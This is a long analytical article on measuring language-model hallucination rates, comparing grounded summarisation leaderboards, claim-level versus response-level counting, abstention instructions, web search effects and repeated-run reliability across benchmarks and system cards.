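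Finally, the new articles are private, whereas the old articles and the models' summaries of them were public, so developers could have trained their models on both, deliberately or not.

None of these changes easily explains why Flash-Lite's rate rose by only 0.4 points, which is within the margin of chance on the old set. Harder articles and a more sensitive detector should have raised its rate too. Vectara points out that several of the models above 10% are "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Such models may be more likely to connect facts and draw conclusions that the article doesn't state. That would fit the pattern, but it is a guess, because these models differ from Flash-Lite in many other ways.

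Vectara could separate most of these causes with little work. Scoring the old summaries with HHEM-2.3 would isolate the effect of the detection model, and having the same models summarise the old articles with the new prompt would isolate the effect of the prompt. Until then, the jump from 1.4% to 15.1% shows how much changing the whole test design can affect the measured rate, but we can't tell how much of the jump is due to document length.

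### FACTS Grounding and evasive answers

A model can avoid faithfulness errors by saying very little. Tamber and colleagues concede that a model that copied out the article would technically never hallucinate. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, tries to keep such responses from scoring well by also checking whether the response is useful.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models with prompts that each contain a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request for a long response, such as a summary, an answer to a question or a rewritten version of the document. Language models acting as judges first disqualify any response that does not fulfil the request, then check whether the remaining responses are fully grounded in the document. A response that avoids the request with a few safe remarks fails at the first step, even if the document supports every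 word.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that the test has 1,719 prompts, 859 of them private. Jacovi and colleagues originally combined the verdicts of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because a single judge might rate responses from its own model family too highly. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first results with a score of 83.6%.

Subtracting that score from 100% gives 16.4%, but this is not a hallucination rate, because it also includes responses that failed the first step. Suppose one model gives 10 evasive responses out of 100 and 5 with unsupported claims, while another gives no evasive responses and 15 with unsupported claims. Both score 85%, but among responses that fulfilled the request, the first model's hallucination rate is 5.6% and the second's is 15%. On Vectara's old leaderboard, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash had rates of 0.7%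 and 1.3%. The published score doesn't show how much of the gap between these figures and 16.4% comes from evasive responses, and how much from longer documents, different tasks and different graders.

Tamber and colleagues treat unhelpful responses in a third way on a newer leaderboard, where failing to produce a meaningful summary counts as a hallucination. The grader, FaithJudge, is a language model that is given other responses to the same source, with human notes on their errors, before it grades a new one. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 15.85%, about ten times its rate on Vectara's old leaderboard. The new leaderboard is also harder, because its summarising task uses articles on which automated detectors had often disagreed, and its other tasks exclude sources on which earlier models had not hallucinated.

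A model's score can also change between versions of FACTS Grounding even if its responses stay the same. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which makes the test part of a larger suite, kept the prompts for version 2 but replaced the judges, so a difference between scores from the two versions may partly reflect the change of judges. For questions that a model may decline, the suite reports accuracy over all questions and over attempted ones. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these figures for GPT-5 as 55.7% and 64.3%, which differ because the model declined 13% of the questions. The Grounding test has no second figure, so an evasive response lowers a model's score as much as an invented one.

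### Why closed-book rankings can differ

Unlike a closed-book test, a grounded test supplies the necessary facts in the prompt, so a model with little knowledge can do well if it stays close to the text. On Vectara's old leaderboard, Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 3.7%, slightly below the 4.2% of Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. The difference is only about four summaries, but nobody would expect the two models to be close on a test of specialist knowledge. Extensive knowledge may even be a disadvantage in a grounded test, because it gives a model more to add that isn't in the document.

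The two kinds of test can also rank the same models in opposite orders. On Vectara's old leaderboard, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% and Llama 3.1 405B had a rate of 3.9%. On HalluLens's Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o was wrong in 45% of its attempted answers and Llama in 27%. This counts against the claim on Vectara's old results page that the summarisation rate is a good guide to how truthful models are overall.

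Two models are too few to show whether the rankings correlate in general, and the answer also depends on which closed-book measure is used. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6% on Vectara's new articles and ranked outside the top 25. On AA-Omniscience, its accuracy was 54%, well above Claude Opus 4.5's 43%. Its results on the two tests therefore seem to conflict when AA-Omniscience is scored by accuracy, but it does badly on both when the measure is Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, which was 88%.

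Even grounded tests can rank the same models quite differently. Tamber and colleagues compared the ranking of ten models on Vectara's old leaderboard with a ranking based on human annotators' checks of summaries of 75 of its articles. The two rankings put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite order, a rank correlation of about 0.29, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. FaithJudge's ranking differed from the annotators' on only six pairs, a correlation of about 0.73. Detectors often disagreed on these 75 articles, so agreement over the whole set may be better. A weak correlation between Vectara's ranking and a closed-book ranking could therefore come from detection errors as easily as from a real difference between models' ability to summarise a document faithfully and their ability to recall facts.

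### True additions from background knowledge

Another of Vectara's early examples was a single sentence about Veeru Devgan, an Indian film director and stunt choreographer. PaLM's chat version expanded it into a paragraph. It correctly added that Devgan was the father of the actor Ajay Devgn, but it also called him the father of the director Anil Devgan, who is Veeru's brother. Neither claim is in the source, but only the second would mislead a reader.

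FaithBench, the collection of human annotations behind the comparison of ten models, labels additions "benign" if the source doesn't support them but background knowledge does. FaithBench's own detector tests grouped benign summaries with consistent ones, while Tamber and colleagues left them out of the same kind of test. Of the 750 summaries, 396 contained an unwanted hallucination according to most annotators, and another 84 had nothing worse than a benign one. The hallucination rate is therefore 53% if benign additions are allowed and 64% if they are treated as hallucinations. Neither figure counts any of the 67 questionable cases. Both rates are high because the articles were chosen to be difficult, and the 11-point gap may be smaller on ordinary articles.

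There are good reasons to count true additions as errors. Vectara's new prompt forbids them, so adding them breaks the user's instructions. Readers can't confirm them by checking the summary against its source. Allowing them would require the grader to decide what is true about the world, and avoiding that is the main advantage of a grounded test. A model that adds true details from memory may also add false ones in the same way, as the Devgan summary illustrates.

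But a strict count exaggerates how often readers are misled. Someone who asks for a plain explanation of a medical report may want the model to define a term that the report doesn't explain. For that task, a rubric that penalises every true addition would favour a less helpful model.

Automated graders may not apply either rule consistently. When Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to classify the FaithBench summaries as consistent or inconsistent, it flagged 34 of the 84 benign cases. Its rate therefore includes some true additions and omits others. If unsupported but true statements were counted separately, a law firm could add them to the total and a patient-information service could leave them out, but someone would have to check each addition against an outside source.

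## Long answers and conversations: counting claims or counting responses

A chatbot response often contains ten or more statements, and one or two of them may be wrong. Vectara's leaderboard counts a whole summary as a failure if one detail is unsupported, but most tests of long, open-ended answers split each answer into claims and check each one, which gives a claim-level rate.

### How a grader checks a long answer

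Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced the standard method in *FActScore* (2023), a test in which models write biographies of notable people. A grader splits each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks whether a chosen knowledge source supports them. A biography's score is the share of its facts that are supported. The model's score is the average over only the prompts it answered, and 1 minus that score is a claim-level hallucination rate. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can improve its score by abstaining often or stating fewer facts, because the formula doesn't reward completeness.

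*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the test, lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and the entries in the source do not conflict or overlap. These assumptions are reasonable for dates and birthplaces but much less so for a claim about what a court ruling means.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024, along with a question set called LongFact. It uses a language model to extract claims that make sense on their own and look for evidence on the web. For each claim, the model writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that the search tool returns snippets rather than whole pages, so SAFE may mark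 a true claim as unsupported because the evidence is in a footnote or table, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

Fan and colleagues built a grader that opens web pages and PDFs, stops searching when it judges the evidence sufficient, and passes unresolved cases to a model with its own search tool. They compared its verdicts with those of two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten responses. SAFE agreed with the students on whether a source supported a claim 81.8% of the time, and the new grader agreed 87.9% of the time, a difference of about seven claims.

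OpenAI changed a different step when it tested GPT-5 on LongFact and FActScore prompts. Its o3 model listed the claims relevant to the prompt, then checked them in batches of ten alongside the full response. Having the full response makes o3 less likely to misread a claim out of context. The total also excludes irrelevant claims, whether they are right or wrong.

### How splitting rules change the rate

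The sentence "Gustave Eiffel, an influential engineer, was born in Dijon in 1832 and died in Paris in 1925" has only one error, the year of death, which was 1923. Its claim-level rate can range from 17% to 100%, depending on the grader's rules.

| How the grader counts | Wrong claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence as one claim | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| One claim for the birth and one for the death | 1 of 2 | 50% |
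| One claim per detail (profession, two places, two years) | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| One per detail, plus "influential", which the grader accepts | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| One per detail, plus "influential", which the grader finds unsupported | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| One per detail, with no evidence found for Dijon and the claim counted as wrong | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| One per detail, with no evidence found for Dijon and the claim dropped | 1 of 4 | 25% |

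Fan and colleagues give a real example of coarse splitting. A model wrote that SimpleQA gathers challenging questions on diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. The last part is wrong, because SimpleQA was designed to have answers that do not change over time. The grader treated the whole statement as one claim and counted it as a hallucination. A finer split would have given one error in three claims.

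FActScore assumes that whether a source supports a claim is beyond dispute, but vague claims, such as calling someone "influential", violate that assumption. If a grader counts these claims and accepts most of them, models that pad their answers with praise and generalities will score higher.

Missing evidence is a problem mainly for obscure subjects, where a search may find nothing even for a true claim. OpenAI's checker can mark a claim as true, false or unsure. If it marks 90 claims out of 100 as true, 4 as false and 6 as unsure, the hallucination rate depends on how the tester treats the unsure claims. The rate is 4% if they stay in the total but don't count as errors, 4.3% if they are dropped, and 10% if they count as errors. Fan and colleagues count a citation as a hallucination if the source cannot be found, but they flag technical failures separately. They left Gemini's web-search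 mode out of their results because their grader could not open the links it returned. If they had treated those links as missing sources, nearly all of them would have counted as hallucinations.

Claim-level rates also depend on how testers average them. Suppose one response has 2 claims, one of them wrong, and another has 18 claims, all correct. Pooling the claims gives a rate of 5%, but averaging the two responses' rates, as FActScore does, gives 25%.

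### From claims to responses

A simple formula links the two units. Suppose every claim has the same chance *r* of being wrong, and one error does not make another more likely. A claim is then right with probability 1 − *r*, and all *n* claims in a response are right with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

At an error rate of 1% per claim, a response with 10 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 100 claims has a 63% chance.

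OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT traffic gives the figures needed to apply the formula, which are each model's share of incorrect claims and its number of correct claims per response. GPT-5 Thinking had 4.5% incorrect claims and 7.2 correct claims per response, so its responses averaged about 7.2 / 0.955 = 7.5 claims each. The formula implies that 29% of responses had at least one error, but the chart reports 4.8%.

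| Model | Incorrect claims | Claims per response | Responses with any error (implied) | Responses with a major error (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The gap exists mainly because only the response-level rate leaves out minor errors. The language model that grades the responses also classifies which errors are major, and the card's section on hallucinations doesn't define "major". When people checked the grader's claims themselves, their judgments of whether a claim was factual matched the grader's only 75% of the time, and agreement on severity could well be lower.

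The independence assumption probably accounts for some of the gap too. Errors tend to come in groups. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name will get several details wrong at once. GPT-5 Thinking averaged about 0.34 errors per response. If no two errors fell in the same response, 34% of responses would contain one. If every claim in the affected responses were wrong, the share would be about 4.5%, assuming responses of equal length. The true share for errors of any severity must be between these two figures, but we can't narrow it down from the chart.

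Variation in length also lowers the figure. If half of the responses had 1 claim and the other half had 14, the average would still be 7.5, but the formula would give 26% instead of 29%.

The severity threshold affects how large an improvement looks. The share of incorrect claims fell by 65% from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, and the share of responses with a major error fell by 78%. The share of responses with any error, calculated with the formula, fell by only 58%. All three figures compare the same two models on the same kind of traffic, and a company could truthfully advertise any of them.

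OpenAI's chart does at least show how many correct claims each model made, which guards against the weakness Min and colleagues identified. GPT-5 Main had a claim-level rate about a quarter lower than GPT-4o's, but it also made 13% fewer correct claims per response, so some of its improvement may come from saying less.

### OpenAI's later figures

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) introduced GPT-5.2. On prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI again measured the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with a major one. The news site Aigazine reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking had errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of responses, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking.

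Four months earlier, GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level rate had been 4.5% and its response-level rate 4.8%. The claim-level rate had since fallen by three quarters, to 1.1%, while the response-level rate had risen by half, to 7.3%. A better model would not produce that pattern, so the test must have changed. With 1.1% of claims wrong, responses would need to average at least 6.6 claims for 7.3% of them to contain a major error. That minimum assumes that every error was major and no two fell in the same response. The first chart implies, under the independence assumption, that about one in seven of GPT-5 Thinking's errors was major. If that were still true, the average response would need nearly 50 claims. Either the new grader found many more claims in each response or it called many more errors major.

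Absolute and relative figures can also give different impressions of the same change. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, describes responses with errors as 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, while the system card describes the new model as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Aigazine's figures fit both descriptions, since a drop from 8.8% to 5.8% is three percentage points, or about a third.

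In 2026 OpenAI moved to harder prompts and dropped the severity threshold. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It reports whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. The second result is less surprising because the conversations were chosen for errors that older models had made.

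OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, adds prompts representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations and a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. It measures the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one error of any severity. OpenAI warns that these rates do not represent ordinary use. They also can't be compared with the response-level rates from 2025, because those left out minor errors.

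The August update summarises the results as a cut of roughly 60% in Sol's "factual error rates" on all three sets, compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. It doesn't specify whether these rates are per claim or per response, and the difference can be large when errors are common. If responses have 10 claims each and the claim-level rate falls by 60%, from 10% to 4%, the response-level rate falls from 65% to 34% under the formula, a cut of only 48%. If the claim-level rate falls from 1% to 0.4%, both cuts are about 60%.

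### HalluHard and claims with citations

HalluHard, the benchmark for which Fan and colleagues built their grader, tests models in conversations rather than on single answers. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One coding prompt asks for five Scala libraries for a specific networking task, which may lead a model to invent some if it can't produce five real ones. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

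In the legal, research and medical conversations, the grader checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Code rarely comes with citations, so in the coding conversations the grader fails a whole response if its code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The published results use 500 of the 950 opening questions.

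| Model | Web search | Legal (claims) | Research (claims) | Medical (claims) | Coding (responses) | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | On | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

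GPT-5.2 Thinking has the lower average hallucination rate without web search, but Opus 4.5 does with it. Search does not help in every field, since Opus's rate in coding and GPT-5.2's in law both rose by a few points.

The published average mixes two units. Opus's 33.0% in law is a share of claims, while its 29.0% in coding is a share of responses, so the two rates are not comparable. If each claim has an independent 33% chance of failing, more than 85% of responses with five claims contain at least one failure. Excluding the coding column nearly doubles the gap between the models' averages with search, which become 31% for Opus and 46% for GPT-5.2.

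These rates are far higher than those on earlier tests of long answers. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can reach rates as low as about 1% on LongFact without browsing. On HalluHard without search, GPT-5 Thinking had a rate of 87% in research and 84% in medicine. Harder questions explain part of the difference, since half of the research questions come from papers with at most 30 citations. HalluHard also counts a different kind of error. It checks whether the cited source supports the claim, so a true statement with the wrong citation is a hallucination, and a model without search has to recall its sources from memory. The errors it counts are closer to faithfulness errors against documents the model picked itself than to the factuality errors LongFact counts.

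Fan and colleagues report the two checks separately for research questions. With search on, 7.0% of Opus's claims and 6.4% of GPT-5.2's failed the check that the source exists, so a tester who counted only invented references would find the two models about equal. On the check that the source supports the claim, the failure rates were 29.5% for Opus and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Some of that gap may come from the models' choice of sources. Claude cites more encyclopaedic pages and GPT cites more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models cannot open from a search result.

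The number of turns also affects the measured rate. In the HalluHard domains that require citations, rates rose in later turns, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later, and a claim-level count can include the same bad reference several times. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation as broad requests narrowed to fixing one function. A single-turn version of HalluHard would therefore have lower rates in law and higher rates in coding. The follow-up questions also depend on what the model has already written, so each model gets a somewhat different test after the first turn.

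To limit costs, the grader checks five randomly chosen claims per response. This stops long responses from dominating the total. Fan and colleagues argue that it also stops models from gaining by writing less, but a random sample from a short, cautious answer will still contain mostly safe claims. The sampling also makes the results look more precise than they are, because each claim-level figure rests on up to 1,500 claims from only 100 conversations, in which errors recur.

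Long answers also give models fewer occasions to abstain. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues saw far more abstentions than in the long conversations. Models declined more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones, for which they tended to guess. In a long answer, a model can also leave out an uncertain detail instead of guessing or abstaining, and neither claim-level nor response-level rates record that omission.

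### When one fragment fails a response

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared counting claims with counting responses on 2,170 questions about images. Their response-level metric uses lists of right and wrong answers for each question. The grader first checks for a match with a wrong answer and fails the response if it finds one, even if the right answer also appears. In one item, the correct colour of a car is blue, and the listed wrong answers are yellow and red. A model that replies "blue" would pass, but it risks failing if it also mentions a red van nearby.

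By this metric, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 26% and Gemini 3 Pro 32%. The whole gap comes from open-ended questions, where the rates were 29% and 40%; on yes-or-no questions, they were 22% and 21%. Zhou and colleagues attribute Gemini's higher rates to its longer answers, which give the grader more text to match. Their two claim-level metrics suggest that Gemini is not substantially more prone to fabrication than GPT-5.

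That is a good argument for counting claims, but the same study also contains evidence against doing so. The response-level metric matched human verdicts 74% of the time, while the claim-level metrics matched them only 64% and 62% of the time. A single score from 0 to 10 for the whole response did best, at 80%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people judge severity by overall impression. If so, readers may care more about whether an error spoils the whole answer than about what fraction of the answer is wrong.

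Zhou and colleagues also offer an alternative to OpenAI's split between major and minor errors. They give each question a risk level from 1 to 5 and weight the results by it, so a failure on a medical scan can count five times as much as one on the colour of a car. Because the weight is set for each question, a harmless slip in describing the scan counts as much as a missed tumour unless the tester also grades the error itself.

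## Experiments that vary the prompt, the tools or the run

Vectara changed several parts of its test at once, so nobody can tell which change raised GPT-5's rate the most. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the model and the questions fixed and changing one condition, such as the wording of the prompt or access to a search engine. Any difference in the rate then comes from that condition or from chance. In practice, researchers often change two or three conditions at once.

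### Asking what a thing means or whether it exists

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked language models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names. They made the terms by splicing words from real ones, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and the names by recombining parts of real names. They discarded anything that appeared in Dolma, a collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books and papers. There is nothing to know about the remaining terms and names, so any response other than an abstention counts as a hallucination, and the grader needs no reference answer.

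Six small open-weight models hallucinated on 33.4% of questions about what a concept means, but on only 16.2% of questions about whether it exists. This is probably because "What does X mean?" presupposes that X exists, so the model has to contradict the user to answer correctly. The question about existence is also easier to pass, since a model that always answered "no" would have a hallucination rate of zero.

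The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives hallucination rates on a subset of about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |

Llama's rate is more than three times GPT-OSS's on questions about existence, but GPT-OSS's is about sixty times Llama's on questions about dates. A tester who used only one of these wordings could have ranked either model first, depending on which one they chose. The effect of wording also depends on the subject. For invented names of events, conferences and creative works, Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same rate on questions about existence (29.3%) as on those about meaning (28.6%).

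With more reasoning, GPT-OSS's rate fell from 55% to 41% on meaning and from 55% to 31% on dates. But at the higher setting the model often reached its length limit before answering, and Jung and Gonen calculated its rates only from runs with a final answer. The rates at the two settings therefore come from somewhat different sets of questions, so the real effect of reasoning could be larger or smaller.

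A low hallucination rate on PhantomBench can also come from a general reluctance to answer. Jung and Gonen asked the same kinds of question about common, real concepts and found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts tended to abstain more on real ones too. One of these was Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest hallucination rate of the six models on the full test, at 7.3%. Papers that report a hallucination rate on invented concepts should therefore also report the abstention rate on real ones.

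Abstentions can also contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found false or invented information about related concepts in 11 of them. PhantomBench's rate leaves out these errors, but a claim-level test would count them.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even if the meaning stays the same. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) calls this prompt multiplicity and reports over 50% inconsistency on some benchmarks, including Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucination. An inconsistent model may still be right under most wordings, so this figure isn't an error rate. The overall error rate can stay the same across wordings while the questions the model gets wrong change. If two versions of a prompt each give 30% wrong answers, the share of questions the model gets wrong under at least one version could be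 anywhere from 30% to 60%.

Ganesh and colleagues argue that testers need to measure consistency to tell different harms apart. A model that gives everyone the same false answer can spread a misconception widely, while one whose answers change with the phrasing of the prompt gives users a reason to distrust it, and a single hallucination rate does not distinguish between the two.

### Telling the model to abstain

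Formatting instructions can make a model less likely to abstain. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and checked whether GPT-5.2 Thinking would answer anyway. It answered more often than earlier models did, partly because some prompts contained strict requirements such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows such an instruction cannot say that the chart is missing.

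*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested the opposite kind of instruction, which told models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Of the 50 questions in the test, ten were answerable from the supplied text. In the other 40, the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or the prompt demanded a confident answer that the text didn't support. The hallucination rate is the share of all 50 questions that a model answered when it should have abstained.

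| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Answerable questions refused with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 0 of 10 |

The loss of correct answers looks small because only a fifth of the questions were answerable. In 1,000 questions with this mix, the instruction would prevent 380 hallucinations by GPT-4o-mini and lose 20 correct answers. If 900 of the 1,000 were answerable, it would prevent about 48 hallucinations and lose 90 correct answers. These projections are rough, because one refusal among ten answerable questions is compatible with a true refusal rate from under 1% to about 45%.

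Part of the instruction's benefit comes from telling the model how the tester will grade it. Without the instruction, 10 of GPT-4o-mini's 19 hallucinations came from questions where two sources contradicted each other. The model had no way of knowing that the tester required it to abstain on these.

In a second test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. Without the abstention instruction, all three models had a hallucination rate of 100%. With it, the two GPT-4o models had a rate of 0% and GPT-3.5-turbo 38%. But a response counted as an abstention only if it began with the word "abstain", and a model without the instruction would hardly ever start that way, even to admit that it didn't know. The 100% rates therefore result mostly from the grading rule. AA-Omniscience includes an abstention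 instruction in every prompt, so its rates already reflect whatever effect the instruction has.

Hintsanen also tried a filter outside the model. It compared three answers to the same question, checked whether a rephrased question got a similar answer, and measured how many of the answer's words appeared in the supplied text. If the combined support was too low, it blocked the answer. The filter refused none of the answerable questions, but both GPT-4o models still hallucinated on 70% of the questions with contradictory sources. They consistently repeated one source's answer, which the filter counted as good support. This fits another finding by Ganesh and colleagues, that methods for detecting hallucinations pick up consistency rather than correctness.

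### Adding clinical details or a web search

In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) found fewer hallucinations when the prompt included extra information about the patient. They showed 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images to seven models from around early 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Each model saw every image twice, once with only the question "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint added. Radiologists counted a reading as hallucinated if it described a finding that wasn't in the image, or misidentified the type of image or the body part.

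The published rate fell from 83.5% to 67.4% with the clinical details. However, the count printed next to the 83.5% is 1,026 out of 1,260 readings, or 81.4%, so the fall may be 14 percentage points rather than 16.

The two conditions differed in more than the clinical details. The longer prompt also named the type of image, which was part of what the radiologists were grading. This can explain only a little of the fall, because mistakes about the image type or body part were rare, at 6.8% of readings without the details and 2.5% with them. The longer prompt also asked which finding had led to the diagnosis, and asking for one finding may change how many a model describes.

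The share of correct diagnoses rose from 10.6% to 24.0%, but the models often justified them with the patient's symptoms rather than the image. A model that discusses symptoms has fewer chances to invent a finding, so the lower hallucination rate doesn't show that the models read the images better. The researchers also counted refusals to interpret a CT image as hallucinations, whereas PhantomBench counts them as successes.

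Web search affects hallucination rates more on some questions than on others. OpenAI tested GPT-5 Thinking and o3 on three public sets of prompts in August 2025, and published the claim-level rates in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Model | Prompts | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
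| GPT-5 Thinking | LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o3 | LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| o3 | FActScore, biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing cut o3's hallucination rate by about a quarter on concepts and by about three quarters on biographies, probably because biographies depend on dates and places that a model often gets wrong from memory but can easily look up. The rate was four times as high on biographies as on concepts without browsing but only about 1.3 times as high with it, so most of the disagreement between these two tests disappears when the model can search.

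The choice of prompts still matters when browsing is on. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports a rate of 4.5% for GPT-5 Thinking on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, which is higher than any of the model's rates in the table, including those without browsing.

A single model can also have two official results on the same test. OpenAI gave o3 a browser when comparing it with ChatGPT agent on short factual questions, and o3 did better than in its own system card, for which OpenAI had tested it without one. Readers comparing figures from different cards should first check whether the model had a browser.

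OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, gives a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in each of five fields, including law and finance. The grader also had web access. If the model and the grader rely on the same mistaken page, the grader will miss the error, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. Ten months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, listed only one hallucination test, on cases that users had flagged.

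Search doesn't always help, as GPT-5.2's HalluHard rate in law showed. Ganesh and colleagues found that retrieval helps but can make answers less consistent, perhaps because a small change in the question brings up different documents. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps chatbots abstain on invented concepts, probably because it returns no matches, but they didn't measure the effect. They add that hospitals and security agencies may not allow a model to search.

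### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. The formula that links wrong claims to wrong responses also applies to repeated runs. If a model has an independent 2% chance of answering each question wrongly in each run, it will answer about 18% of the questions wrongly at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.98¹⁰), although its mean error rate is still 2%.

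The 18% depends on how the errors are spread. All four models in this invented example have the same mean error rate.

| Where the errors fall | Mean error rate | Questions answered wrongly at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every question fails 2% of the time | 2% | 18% |
| A tenth of the questions fail 20% of the time | 2% | 9% |
| 4% of the questions fail half the time | 2% | 4% |
| 2% of the questions always fail | 2% | 2% |

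If runs are independent and the mean rate is 2%, the share of questions that ever go wrong can be anywhere from 2% to 18%. A tester who runs each question once can't tell where in this range a model lies. Someone who asks a single question only needs the mean rate, but a public service whose chatbot answers the same few hundred questions every day also needs to know how many of them ever go wrong, because each of those will eventually mislead somebody.

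For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated repeated responses from several chatbots to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive questions. But the staff found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case where a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

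Daily repetition tests the service people use, but it doesn't hold the model fixed. An answer may change because of random variation, a model update or different search results. It may also change because the facts have changed, as it should. Asking each question several times on the same day would separate random variation from the other causes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, scores models on whether they are right every time. It tested 18 models repeatedly on 544 easy prompts, written in 136 families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The exam counts every kind of wrong answer, so it measures errors more broadly than a hallucination test does.

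The five best models got 96 to 98% of single attempts right, and each got at least one attempt right in every family. They passed only 80.5 to 92.4% of families when every attempt had to be right. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. With 136 families, the 95% margin of error around Astra's 92.4% is about 4.5 percentage points either way, so small gaps between models may be due to chance.

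Much of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities. Four independent attempts, each with a 98% chance of success, would all succeed only 92% of the time. The result still shows that the leading models' remaining errors aren't confined to a few tasks they can never do. Kelly and colleagues point out that people can hand a task to an automated system only if they are confident it will not fail.

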